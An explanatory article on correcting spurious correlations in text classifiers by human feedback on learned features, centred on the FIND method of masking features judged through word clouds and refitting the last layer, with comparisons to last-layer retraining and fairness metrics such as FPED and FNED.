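# Human feedback on the learned features and rules of text models: disabling what is irrelevant and retraining

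## What does it mean to correct a text model's features or rules?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as spam or not spam, a good or bad review, or the occupation of the person in a biography. Developers build one by fitting its parameters to examples that people have already labelled. The fitted model may give the right label for a bad reason. For example, it may label a biography "nurse" because it contains "she", and so mislabel biographies of male nurses. Human feedback on features and rules is a family of methods for repairing such faults. A person examines the patterns that the model detects internally (learned features) or readable statements about its behaviour (rules), and marks those that have no bearing on the label. The developers then retrain the model to rely on the rest.

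### A classifier in two parts

Neural text classifiers generally have two parts, which Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, write down as follows. A feature extractor turns the text into a list of numbers, f. Each number is a learned feature, a quantity that rises when the text contains some pattern that proved useful in training. The classification part multiplies every feature by a weight for each class, adds a constant per class, and converts the totals into probabilities:

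p = softmax(W f + b)

The table of weights W has a row for each class and a column for each feature, and b holds the constants. Softmax raises e to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities add up to one.

The classifiers in *FIND* were convolutional networks, which slide short windows over the text. They had 30 learned features, ten for each window length of two, three and four words. With two classes, the classification part had 60 weights and two constants, few enough for a person to go through. By comparison, BERT-base, a widely used language model, has 768 features at the same point. The weights are also easy to interpret. In a model for restaurant reviews, one feature whose characteristic phrases included the word "delicious" had a weight of 0.137 for the positive class and −0.135 for the negative class, so it pushed the prediction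 towards "positive". It is harder to find out what a feature responds to, because the features have no labels.

Older papers often call the words of the input "features". *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), for example, uses the term "feature engineering" for an experiment in which people deleted words. A learned feature is a quantity in the network, not a word in the text, so readers have to check which meaning each paper uses.

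### Right labels for wrong reasons

A spurious correlation occurs when an input signal is linked to a label in the training data but is not a reason for that label. Researchers in this area repeatedly use two data sets that illustrate the problem.

20 Newsgroups is a collection of posts to online discussion groups, often used to train classifiers to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, on this task and found that its predictions relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Removing the message headers does not solve the problem. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues removed headers and footers, but their networks still relied on the names of prolific authors,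 such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider. Even punctuation can indicate the class, since authors have their own habits.

The support vector machine labelled 94.0% of unseen newsgroup posts correctly, but only 57.3% of web pages about the same two subjects (819 pages per class), where guessing would give 50%. Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a version on data from which they had removed many of the irrelevant words by hand. Its accuracy was lower on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). A developer who compared the two only on newsgroup posts would have chosen the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

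The other data set, from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), contains 397,340 English biographies collected from the web and covers 28 occupations. The classifier has to predict a person's occupation from their biography without its opening sentence, which names the job. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. A simple word-based classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it got right. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues later narrowed the task to distinguishing surgeons from nurses.

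De-Arteaga and colleagues tried to narrow the gaps between men and women by deleting first names and words like "she" and "his". Overall accuracy stayed roughly the same and the gaps narrowed, but they remained large in some occupations. A separate network could still predict the subject's gender from the scrubbed text 68.2% of the time on a balanced sample, against 50% by chance, and words such as "women" and "husband" now served as proxies for gender. They judged that deleting every word that correlates with gender was not feasible. Working on learned features is appealing partly because one feature can respond to many phrases that a word list would have to list individually.

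The two data sets need different tests. "Keith" is not expected to signal atheism outside the newsgroups, so testing on text from another source exposes a model's reliance on the name. Most nurses are women, however, so a model that relies on gender can also do well on new biographies. An average score hides its errors, which fall on male nurses and female surgeons.

### Explain, collect feedback, update

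The survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) describes the repair of such faults in natural language processing (NLP) models as a loop of three steps. Developers show people an explanation of the model, collect their feedback, and use it to update the model. The loop may run once or several times. Feedback can come from the developers themselves, specialists such as doctors, or ordinary users.

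A local explanation accounts for one prediction, typically by giving each word an attribution score, a number for how much that word contributed. A global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over all inputs. Neither can simply replace the other, since a word that decides one prediction may hardly matter elsewhere. Local explanations also require a lot of reading, because someone has to inspect them one example at a time. Global explanations avoid that work, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn that they can be too coarse to reveal less obvious faults.

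What people can correct depends largely on what they are shown. In word-level feedback, they mark words as relevant or irrelevant to the label. In feature-level feedback, they judge a learned feature, which *FIND* shows as a word cloud of the phrases that activate it. In rule-level feedback, they accept, reject or edit a statement about the model, such as that swapping one phrase for an equivalent one changes its answer.

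The survey sorts the updates that follow into three kinds:

- **Changing the parameters.** If the explanation displays the model's own weights, people can adjust them directly. Kulesza and colleagues, in work from 2009 and 2015, let users move the bars of a chart that stood for word weights. No retraining is necessary, but an adjustment made with one text in mind affects all the others, so users need to see the overall effect at once.
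- **Changing the training data.** Developers correct wrong labels, delete irrelevant words or add new examples, and then retrain. This works with any model, since it touches only the data.
- **Changing the training process.** Developers add a penalty when the model's attribution scores conflict with the feedback, for example, or disable certain features and make the model learn with what is left.

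| Level of feedback | What the person judges | Scope of explanation | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Words in the input | Mostly local | Any of the three |
| Feature | A quantity inside the network | Global | Training process: disable the feature, then refit |
| Rule | A statement about the model's behaviour | Global | Training data: add examples that counter the fault |

The boundaries between the survey's categories are a little arbitrary. Disabling a feature fixes its contribution at zero, which changes the parameters, but the survey classifies it under the training process because retraining follows.

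In 2021 there was little research behind the feature and rule rows of this table. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni followed citations and checked 234 search results by hand to select 15 studies for their survey. Seven collected feedback on words or word scores, one on learned features and one on rules. The feature study was *FIND*, which Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had written with Lucia Specia. The feature and rule studies were also the only two to use global explanations alone. All 15 studies used English data, only two tested pre-trained language models such as BERT, and nobody had compared the update techniques across tasks and models.

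### How to measure a correction

A small invented case shows why a single score is not enough. Suppose a surgeon-or-nurse classifier labels 800 biographies with these results:

| Group | Biographies | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 300 | 288 | 96% |
| Female surgeons | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Male nurses | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Female nurses | 360 | 342 | 95% |

Overall accuracy is 738 out of 800, or about 92%.

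**Macro F1** gives each class equal weight, however rare. For the class "nurse", precision is the share of the model's "nurse" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of actual nurses that it finds. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. Macro F1 is usually the average of the F1 scores of all classes. Here it is 0.92, which does not reveal any trouble with male nurses.

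Opitz and Burst (2019) pointed out in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the name also covers two formulas. One averages the F1 scores of the classes. The other averages precision and recall over the classes and then computes F1 from those averages. Suppose a model sees 100 surgeons and 50 nurses, recognises all the nurses and half the surgeons, and labels the other surgeons as nurses. The first formula gives 0.67 and the second gives 0.75. The difference can reach 0.5 and can change which classifier ranks higher. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) lists several papers that explicitly use the second, less common formula. *FIND* appears to use it too. For one model, it reports class scores of 0.758 and 0.666, which average 0.712, but a macro F1 of 0.732. Comparisons within a paper are safe, but small differences between papers may come from the formula.

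An **out-of-distribution score** is accuracy or macro F1 on data from a different source, such as the religion web pages for a model trained on 20 Newsgroups. A successful correction may well lower the score on the original test data a little, because the spurious signal helped there.

**Worst-group accuracy** is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, 70% in the invented case. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines a group as a combination of a label and a spurious attribute, so two occupations and two genders make four groups. One of its tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" are spuriously linked to contradiction in that data. A BERT model reached 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% on its worst group. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025)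 still targets worst-group accuracy. To compute worst-group accuracy, researchers must know which attribute to suspect and have it recorded for each test example, so the measure cannot reveal a spurious correlation that nobody thought of.

The **false positive equality difference** (FPED) and **false negative equality difference** (FNED) measure how unevenly errors fall. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, worked on classifiers for toxic comments, which gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". With T as the set of groups, the definitions are:

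FPED = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|, summed over every group t in T

FNED = Σ |FNR − FNRₜ|, summed over every group t in T

FPR is the false positive rate over all the data and FPRₜ is the rate within group t; FNR and FNRₜ are the corresponding false negative rates. If "nurse" is the positive class, a false positive is a surgeon whom the model labels a nurse. In the invented case, the model mislabels 12 of 300 male surgeons (0.04) and 20 of 100 female surgeons (0.20), or 32 of 400 surgeons overall (0.08). FPED is therefore |0.08 − 0.04| + |0.08 − 0.20| = 0.16. A false negative is a nurse whom the model labels a surgeon. The false negative rates are 0.30 for men, 0.05 for women and 0.075 overall, so FNED is 0.225 + 0.025 = 0.25. Lower values of FPED and FNED mean that the model treats the groups more evenly.

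A model that answers "nurse" every time scores a perfect zero on both measures, so low scores do not mean a better classifier and should be reported with accuracy or macro F1. The scores also depend on how many groups are included in the sum. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues use two, male and female, which they identify by word lists. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, sum over a set of identity terms. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, add that error rates hold only for one cut-off, the probability above which a text counts as positive, and that moving it can change the result drastically.

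The choice of test sentences also affects the measured gaps between groups. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the large language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hateful, against at most 3.6% for other groups. The excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points when the sentences stayed the same and only the identity changed, so much of the original gap came from differences in the sentences used to test each group. But gaps in false negatives, where the model missed hateful statements, largely remained under the same control.

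## How is a learned feature shown to people and switched off?

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues proposed FIND (Feature Investigation and Disabling) to correct a trained text classifier through its learned features. It needs only the model and the original training data. For every feature, the developers find the phrases that make it respond, show them to people as a word cloud, and ask which class the phrases fit. If the answer differs from the class that the feature supports, the developers switch the feature off. They then refit the classification part using the remaining features.

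### Tracing a feature back to words

FIND uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to work out which words produced a feature's value. Researchers first developed LRP for image classifiers, to highlight the pixels behind a prediction. LRP divides the value of one unit in the network among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. It usually starts from the model's output, but FIND starts from a learned feature to find what that feature responds to.

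Suppose unit k computes its value from n units in the layer below:

xₖ = g(Σ xⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ), summed over every unit j

Here wⱼₖ is the weight between units j and k, bₖ is a constant and g is a non-linear function. The contribution of unit j is its own term plus an equal share of the constant:

zⱼₖ = xⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ/n

If unit k has relevance Rₖ, it passes this amount to unit j:

Rⱼ←ₖ = Rₖ × zⱼₖ / (ε + Σ zⱼₖ), with the sum again over every unit j

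For example, if two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit whose relevance is 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The small number ε, which Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues set to 10⁻⁷, stabilises the division. At the bottom of their network, 300 numbers represent each word, and the word's score is the sum of their relevance.

In a convolutional network, each feature comes from a filter that computes a value for every window of words, and the network keeps only the largest value. A single phrase therefore determines the feature for any one text, and all the other words score zero. The word cloud collects these phrases from the training texts and prints them larger if they gave the feature a higher value. One cloud for a two-word filter included "love love", "love my" and "loves his".

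The features in these networks are never negative, so one cloud per feature is enough. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also tried a recurrent network that reads the text word by word in both directions. Its features can be negative, so they made two clouds for each feature, one of words that raise its value and one of words that lower it. They suspected that these pairs did not describe the features accurately, so the rest of FIND depends on a display that suits the type of network. Word clouds can also show the people judging them sensitive passages from the training data.

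### Asking people and comparing the answer with the weights

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Ten workers judged each cloud. For the classifier that distinguishes surgeons from nurses, the workers chose from three answers: surgeon, nurse, or "it could be either". The researchers trained three versions of the model for each task, with 30 features per version, so each task required 90 clouds and 900 answers.

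The workers judge only the phrases. The developers then look up which class the feature supports, meaning the class for which it has the larger weight. Only the difference between the weights matters, because adding the same amount to every class's total leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. One feature in a restaurant-review model had a weight of 0.209 for "positive" and 0.385 for "negative", so it supported "negative", but some workers thought its phrases were positive.

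In the surgeon-nurse task, the developers disabled a feature unless the majority chose the class that its weights supported. This rule removes features whose phrases are irrelevant to both classes, as well as features whose phrases are relevant but push the prediction toward the wrong class.

Workers who share the bias in the data may see a word cloud full of "she", answer "nurse", and so confirm the faulty weights. In their instructions, Lertvittayakumorn and colleagues told workers not to treat gender-related terms as a sign of either occupation.

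An initial test of the word clouds used a graded question instead. Workers said whether each cloud "mostly" or "partially" conveyed positive or negative sentiment, or conveyed neither. Each answer scored from −2 to 2 depending on how well it matched the weights, and the 30 features were ranked by average score. A ranking lets developers choose how many features to disable, whereas the majority rule decides on each feature separately.

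### Switching the feature off

To disable features, FIND adds a mask Q to the classification part:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

Q has the same shape as the table of weights W, so each feature has its own column. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each weight by the entry in the same position of Q. All entries of Q start at one, which leaves the model unchanged. To disable feature i, the developers set column i of Q to zero. The feature extractor still computes the feature, but its value no longer affects any class's score.

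The mask also prevents refitting from bringing the feature back. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would change the error. With the usual cross-entropy error L, the gradient for one training text is:

∂L/∂Wⱼᵢ = (pⱼ − yⱼ) Qⱼᵢ fᵢ

Here pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j, and yⱼ is one for the correct class and zero for the others. When Qⱼᵢ is zero, the gradient is zero, however wrong the prediction is. Even if some other part of training changed the stored weight, multiplying it by zero would still cancel its effect. FIND keeps Q fixed during refitting because training could otherwise switch disabled features back on.

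FIND also freezes the feature extractor. In the surgeon-nurse model, this fixes the 27,030 parameters of the convolutional filters and leaves only the 62 parameters of the classification part to retrain. Disabling a feature takes two of those 62 out of use. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues do not explain the freeze, but there are two good reasons for it. People approved the remaining features by looking at their word clouds, which would no longer be accurate if the filters changed. The training data also still contain the spurious correlation, so a trainable filter that had responded to something else could learn to respond to "she".

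### A worked example, and what refitting repairs

An invented model with three features shows the arithmetic. The features respond to surgery terms, "she" and nursing terms. For the biography of one female surgeon, their values are f = (1.5, 1.0, 0). The surgeon weights are (1, −2, −0.5), the nurse weights are the opposite, and both constants are zero. The totals are:

surgeon: (1 × 1.5) + (−2 × 1.0) + (−0.5 × 0) = −0.5

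nurse: (−1 × 1.5) + (2 × 1.0) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.5

The probability of "surgeon" is e^−0.5 / (e^−0.5 + e^0.5) = 0.27, so the model labels her a nurse. Workers answer "it could be either" for the "she" cloud, but its weights support "nurse". The developers therefore set the second column of Q to zero. The totals become 1.5 and −1.5, and the probability of "surgeon" rises to 0.95.

Masking can also make correct predictions wrong. For a female nurse who assists in operations, with feature values (0.8, 1.0, 1.0), the original model gives "nurse" a probability of 0.97, but masking lowers it to 0.35. The original model relied heavily on "she" to identify nurses, so its weights for nursing terms stayed small. According to the project's code page by Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, the model needs fine-tuning "to fully exploit the remaining features".

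Refitting could, for instance, change the nursing-term weights from −0.5 and 0.5 to −1.5 and 1.5. The nurse's probability would then recover to 0.80, and the surgeon's would stay at 0.95 because her biography contains no nursing terms.

Refitting can also correct the constants. Suppose the "she" feature has an average value of 0.5 over the training data. It then adds −2 × 0.5 = −1 to the average surgeon total and +1 to the average nurse total. Masking removes both contributions, so the model leans towards "surgeon" even if the other features are uninformative. Changing the constants from (0, 0) to (−1, 1) would restore the averages. In general, the constant for class j needs to change by Wⱼᵢ times the average of fᵢ. The features in FIND's networks are never negative, so the average is above zero for any feature that responds at all. Fixing the feature at its average instead of at zero would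 have the same effect as adjusting the constants.

The table shows the probability of the correct occupation after each change. The two refits are separate alternatives.

| Biography | Feature values | Original model | "She" masked | Masked, larger nursing weights | Masked, new constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeon | (1.5, 1.0, 0) | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Male surgeon | (1.5, 0, 0) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
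| Female nurse who assists in operations | (0.8, 1.0, 1.0) | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Once the mask is in place, the two surgeons get the same probability whatever the refit does, because their other features are equal. The new constants improve the model's prediction for the nurse but lower its confidence about both surgeons. A real refit would adjust all available weights and constants to reduce the error on the training data. Those data still link gender with occupation, so the refit may give more weight to any remaining feature that carries gender information.

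### Why refitting the last layer can be enough

Refitting the classification part helps only if the frozen extractor already supplies useful features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks that rely on a shortcut have often learned other features too.

In their clearest demonstration, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds on pictures in which 95% of the birds appeared against the matching background, water or land. The networks scored 73.8% on the worst group. When the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, the same networks scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of networks trained on birds without backgrounds. The networks had learned what the birds looked like, but the last layer gave the background too much weight.

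Kirichenko and colleagues' correction, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), keeps the extractor but replaces the last layer with one trained on data in which every group is equally common. They tested it with BERT on two text tasks. In MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task, words like "never" are linked to contradiction. In CivilComments, the model has to detect toxic comments, and mentions of identities such as "Muslim" or "black" are linked to toxicity. They compared training the new layer on a balanced part of the original training data with training it on balanced new data. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

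| Task | Original model | Refitted on balanced training data | Refitted on balanced new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 71.5% (82.5%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 58.0% (92.0%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

New data worked better, particularly on CivilComments, although average accuracy also fell by about five percentage points there. Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation is that the extractor has already fitted the training examples, so the features of rare groups look different in those examples than in unseen ones. FIND refits on texts the extractor has already seen, so it may have the same problem.

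They also trained BERT on a version of CivilComments in which every toxic comment mentioned an identity and no harmless comment did. Worst-group accuracy was 8.4%, but refitting the last layer on balanced data raised it to 66.5%. However, refitting could not recover the harder signal well in an artificial image task. The label depended on whether the lower half of the image showed a car or a truck, but an easily recognised digit in the upper half also matched the label every time.

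On the bird images, training a new last layer on a small balanced set gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.1%, while retraining all layers from scratch on the same set gave 35.6%. This supports freezing the extractor when data are scarce. It does not test FIND's situation, where the full training set is available but still contains the spurious correlation.

Some researchers reported in 2023 that refitting helped even when the new data were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by varying the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the original training and for the refit. Refitting gave significant gains only when its data were more balanced than the original training data. When both stages used ordinary, unbalanced data, refitting either lowered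 worst-group accuracy or made no clear difference on each of the four data sets, which included MultiNLI and CivilComments.

Equal group sizes are not always best, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. One variant, automatic feature reweighting, can improve the balance without group labels. It weights each refit example in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the original model gave to the correct class and γ is a setting developers choose. With γ = 4, a surgeon example with p = 0.27 would count about 15 times as much as one with p = 0.95. Hill and colleagues conclude that this works mainly because it gives more weight to the groups on which the original model performs badly.

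Their result suggests that FIND's refit alone is unlikely to weaken the spurious correlation, because it uses the original data with the original imbalance, although they did not test masked models. The correction has to come from the mask, which depends on the judgments people made about the word clouds. DFR gets its correction from the data, so someone must suspect a particular attribute in advance and label examples by group. FIND needs no such labels, and a word cloud may reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected.

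DFR also switches many features off without anyone looking at them. Kirichenko and colleagues add a penalty on weight size that pushes many weights to exactly zero. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the method on the bird images and on photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appeared only next to benign lesions. On average, 65% of the last-layer weights were zero after refitting on the birds and 96% after refitting on the lesions.

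Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch, the worst group in the original model, rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, which made them the new worst group. Worst-group accuracy therefore rose by about 13 percentage points, from 64.4% to 77.7%.

Le and colleagues also examined which parts of the images activated individual features. Some features with zero weight responded mainly to patches, and some with large weights responded only to lesions. Others responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise, and the refitted model still used some of these mixed features. This evidence comes from a selection of activation maps, which Le and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate. Still, mixed features are a problem for FIND too, because its mask can only keep or remove a whole feature. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues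 list this as a limitation and suggest combining FIND with training methods that separate different patterns into different features.

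## Did switching off features make classifiers fairer and more general?

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues ran three experiments with FIND. The first tested whether people can recognise useful features from word clouds. In the second, they disabled features to reduce gender bias in two classifiers, and in the third, they did so to improve two others on text from new sources. The convolutional networks had 30 features each and took at most 150 words of each text as input. Every score below is an average over three networks that started from different random parameters.

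### Can people tell useful features from useless ones?

In the first experiment, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used little training data so that the networks would learn some useful features and some that fitted only those examples. One task was to label Yelp restaurant reviews as positive or negative, with 500 training reviews. The other was to sort Amazon product reviews into four categories (clothing, digital music, office products and toys), with 100 training reviews.

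On Yelp, one feature scored the maximum of 2.0 on the graded question, so all ten workers must have given the strongest answer that agreed with its weights. Another feature scored −0.7. It supported "negative", but some workers found its phrases positive.

The Amazon task needed a different score because it had four classes. Workers picked the category that fitted the word cloud, or "none". The researchers rescaled the feature's four weights so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1. For example, weights of −0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.3 become 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. The feature's score was the rescaled weight of the chosen category, or 0 if the worker answered "none". This scale cannot separate an irrelevant feature from a harmful one, because a feature also scores 0 when its weight is lowest for the right category.

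The researchers sorted each network's features into the best, middle and worst ten, disabled one or two of these sets, and refitted the classification part. They did the same with recurrent networks. The table gives macro F1 on 38,000 Yelp reviews and 20,000 Amazon reviews.

| Features disabled | Convolutional, Yelp | Convolutional, Amazon | Recurrent, Yelp | Recurrent, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
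| None | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 0.820 |
| Best ten | 0.676 | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| Worst ten | 0.743 | 0.821 | 0.793 | 0.817 |
| Best and middle | 0.599 | 0.556 | 0.763 | 0.734 |
| Best and worst | 0.678 | 0.669 | 0.787 | 0.754 |
| Middle and worst | 0.705 | 0.754 | 0.769 | 0.752 |

The most informative comparisons are between networks that lost the same number of features. As expected, the convolutional networks that kept the better features scored higher in these comparisons on both tasks. A Yelp network scored 0.705 with only its ten best features and 0.599 with only its ten worst. On Amazon, the scores were 0.754 and 0.556. People could therefore tell from the word clouds which features mattered.

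The experiment gives weaker support for the claim that disabling bad features improves a classifier. With the ten worst features disabled, the Yelp networks' score rose by 0.011, less than the standard deviation of 0.04 across the three runs. The Amazon networks' score fell by 0.008. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues conclude that even the lowest-ranked features in the Amazon networks contained some useful information.

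The Yelp gain also depends on the formula for macro F1. The F1 score rose from 0.666 to 0.730 for positive reviews and fell slightly, from 0.758 to 0.754, for negative reviews. Averaging the two class scores gives an increase from 0.712 to 0.742, almost three times the published gain.

### Why the recurrent networks were harder to judge

The recurrent networks also had 30 features, 15 for each reading direction. Workers judged each feature's two word clouds separately, and the researchers added the scores. On Yelp, the resulting ranks did not predict much about the effect of removing features. Removing the ten best-ranked features lowered performance by 0.001, less than removing the worst ten (0.006) or the middle ten (0.014).

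Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the word clouds were the problem. For each training text, a cloud displayed only the three words with the strongest relevance in one direction. In a recurrent network, unlike a convolutional one, a feature's value can depend on all the text processed so far, so three words may summarize the feature poorly.

They also note that disabling two thirds of the features on Yelp lowered macro F1 by less than 5%, which suggests that many recurrent features duplicate one another. If so, even a perfect ranking would produce only small differences, and we cannot tell from the Yelp scores whether the word clouds were at fault.

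The Amazon scores are more favourable to the word clouds. Removing the best, middle and worst ten features lowered the score by 0.024, 0.019 and 0.003, which is the expected order. Removing 20 features lowered it by as much as 0.086, so there was less duplication than on Yelp. The one small exception to the order was that the middle ten features scored 0.754 on their own, while the best ten scored 0.752. People's judgments of recurrent features therefore seem to have been less reliable, but still of some use.

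The researchers suggest changing the recurrent units so that their features can never be negative and need only one cloud each.

### Gender bias in biographies

The first task in the second experiment was to distinguish surgeons from nurses, using 3,832 biographies for training and 1,278 for testing. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues disabled an average of 11.33 of the 30 features, based on the crowd's majority answers. The gap between men and women in false positive rates (FPED) fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the gap in false negative rates (FNED) fell from 0.338 to 0.149.

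Some of the remaining features still responded to gendered phrases, such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students", which most workers reasonably matched to an occupation. The researchers therefore asked one annotator to review all the word clouds again and disable every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gender-related word. This removed 12 features on average and narrowed both gaps further.

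The researchers used the same two procedures on a second task, the detection of abusive language, and the table shows the results for both.

| Task | Who chose the features | Features disabled | Macro F1 | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | Nobody (original) | 0 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Crowd | 11.33 | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Surgeon or nurse | One annotator, stricter rule | 12 | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
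| Abusive or not | Nobody (original) | 0 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Abusive or not | Crowd | 12 | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
| Abusive or not | One annotator, stricter rule | 18 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues describe the annotator's 12 features as 33% of the total, but 12 out of 30 is 40%. They call the fall in macro F1 from 0.950 to 0.933 slight, but the networks made about a third more mistakes on the test biographies. Accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.4%, which is a rise from about 63 mistakes to about 84. Some loss is expected because the test biographies have the same gender imbalance as the training data.

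The crowd and the annotator removed almost the same number of features and ended with almost the same macro F1, but the annotator's choices left smaller gaps, so it mattered which features were removed. It is less clear that one careful person does better than a crowd. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni later recommended collective feedback over individual feedback because people's feedback is not always complete or correct. The surgeon-nurse result does not contradict that advice, since the annotator and the crowd followed different rules. The crowd workers had to say which occupation a word cloud fitted, and "his surgical expertise" does fit a surgeon. A crowd with the annotator's instructions might have made the same choices, and a program that looked for gender words in the clouds might have come close.

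The results also do not show who benefited. FPED and FNED can fall whether the network makes fewer mistakes about female surgeons and male nurses or more mistakes about male surgeons and female nurses. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues do not report accuracy for these four groups, so worst-group accuracy is unknown. The male and female groups can also overlap. A biography of a male surgeon that mentions his wife matches both, because "his" is on the male word list and "wife" is on the female one.

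### Abusive language, where the crowd's choices increased bias

The abusive language task used tweets that Waseem and Hovy collected in 2016. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues treated tweets labelled racist or sexist as abusive and the rest as not abusive. Classifiers trained on this collection tend to flag harmless texts about women as abusive. These errors are false positives, so FPED measures this fault directly.

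Disabling the 12 features that the crowd rejected increased FPED from 0.232 to 0.303, well beyond the standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03. FNED hardly changed. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and gendered, such as "these girls are terrible", and the refitted networks still relied on those features.

The researchers then had one annotator follow a "brutal" policy of disabling every feature that involved gender words, even if it also detected abuse. This removed 18 features and lowered FPED to 0.205 and FNED to 0.184. Both improvements over the original networks are about as large as the standard deviations, so the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence from the surgeon-nurse task.

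The policy also reduced the F1 score for abusive texts from 0.682 to 0.614. Part of that loss may be unavoidable, because sexist tweets count as abusive here and sexism is hard to recognise without words about women. In the surgeon-nurse task, by contrast, gender is no reason for either label, so removing it only stops the network from using a shortcut.

The researchers also tested the same networks on Wikitoxic, a collection of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The crowd's choices increased bias here too. The annotator's choices reduced it, except on FPED, which stayed close to its original value. They also lowered macro F1 by about one percentage point. These results deserve little weight, because the original networks had an F1 score of only 0.179 for abusive comments in this collection.

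The researchers also chose the stricter policy for abusive language after seeing the crowd's choices increase the measured bias, and they evaluated both policies on the same test texts. A fresh data set would have tested the stricter policy better.

### Performance on text from new sources

The third experiment provides the strongest evidence for FIND. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained networks on 863 newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity and tested them on other posts and on the religion web pages. Based on the crowd's answers, they disabled an average of 14.33 features, almost half. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. The gain is several times the original score's standard deviation of 0.01.

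Most of the improvement was in the atheism class, whose F1 score on the web pages rose by about 15 percentage points from 0.567. The original networks relied on posters' names, which are no help on those pages, whereas the features that remained detected words such as "atheists" and "science".

The other task in this experiment was to label reviews as positive or negative. The networks learned from 3,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, which had no obvious artifacts like the posters' names. The crowd's answers still led the researchers to disable six features. One responded to "my", followed by a few words and then "year old", as in "my 3 year old son loves this". The phrase was common in positive clothing reviews, but mentioning a child's age doesn't make a review positive.

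| Training data | Test data | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Newsgroup posts | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Newsgroup posts | Religion web pages | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews | Clothing reviews | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Clothing reviews | Digital music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Clothing reviews | Reviews of mixed products | 0.793 | 0.797 |

The networks also labelled Yelp restaurant reviews, and the average score over the three new sources rose. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found the gains on music and mixed products statistically significant. With 100,000 reviews of mixed products, however, a gain of 0.004 can be significant and still make little practical difference. The music gain looks larger when the F1 scores of the two classes are averaged, rising from 0.681 to 0.695. It came entirely from negative reviews, whose F1 score rose from 0.640 to 0.668.

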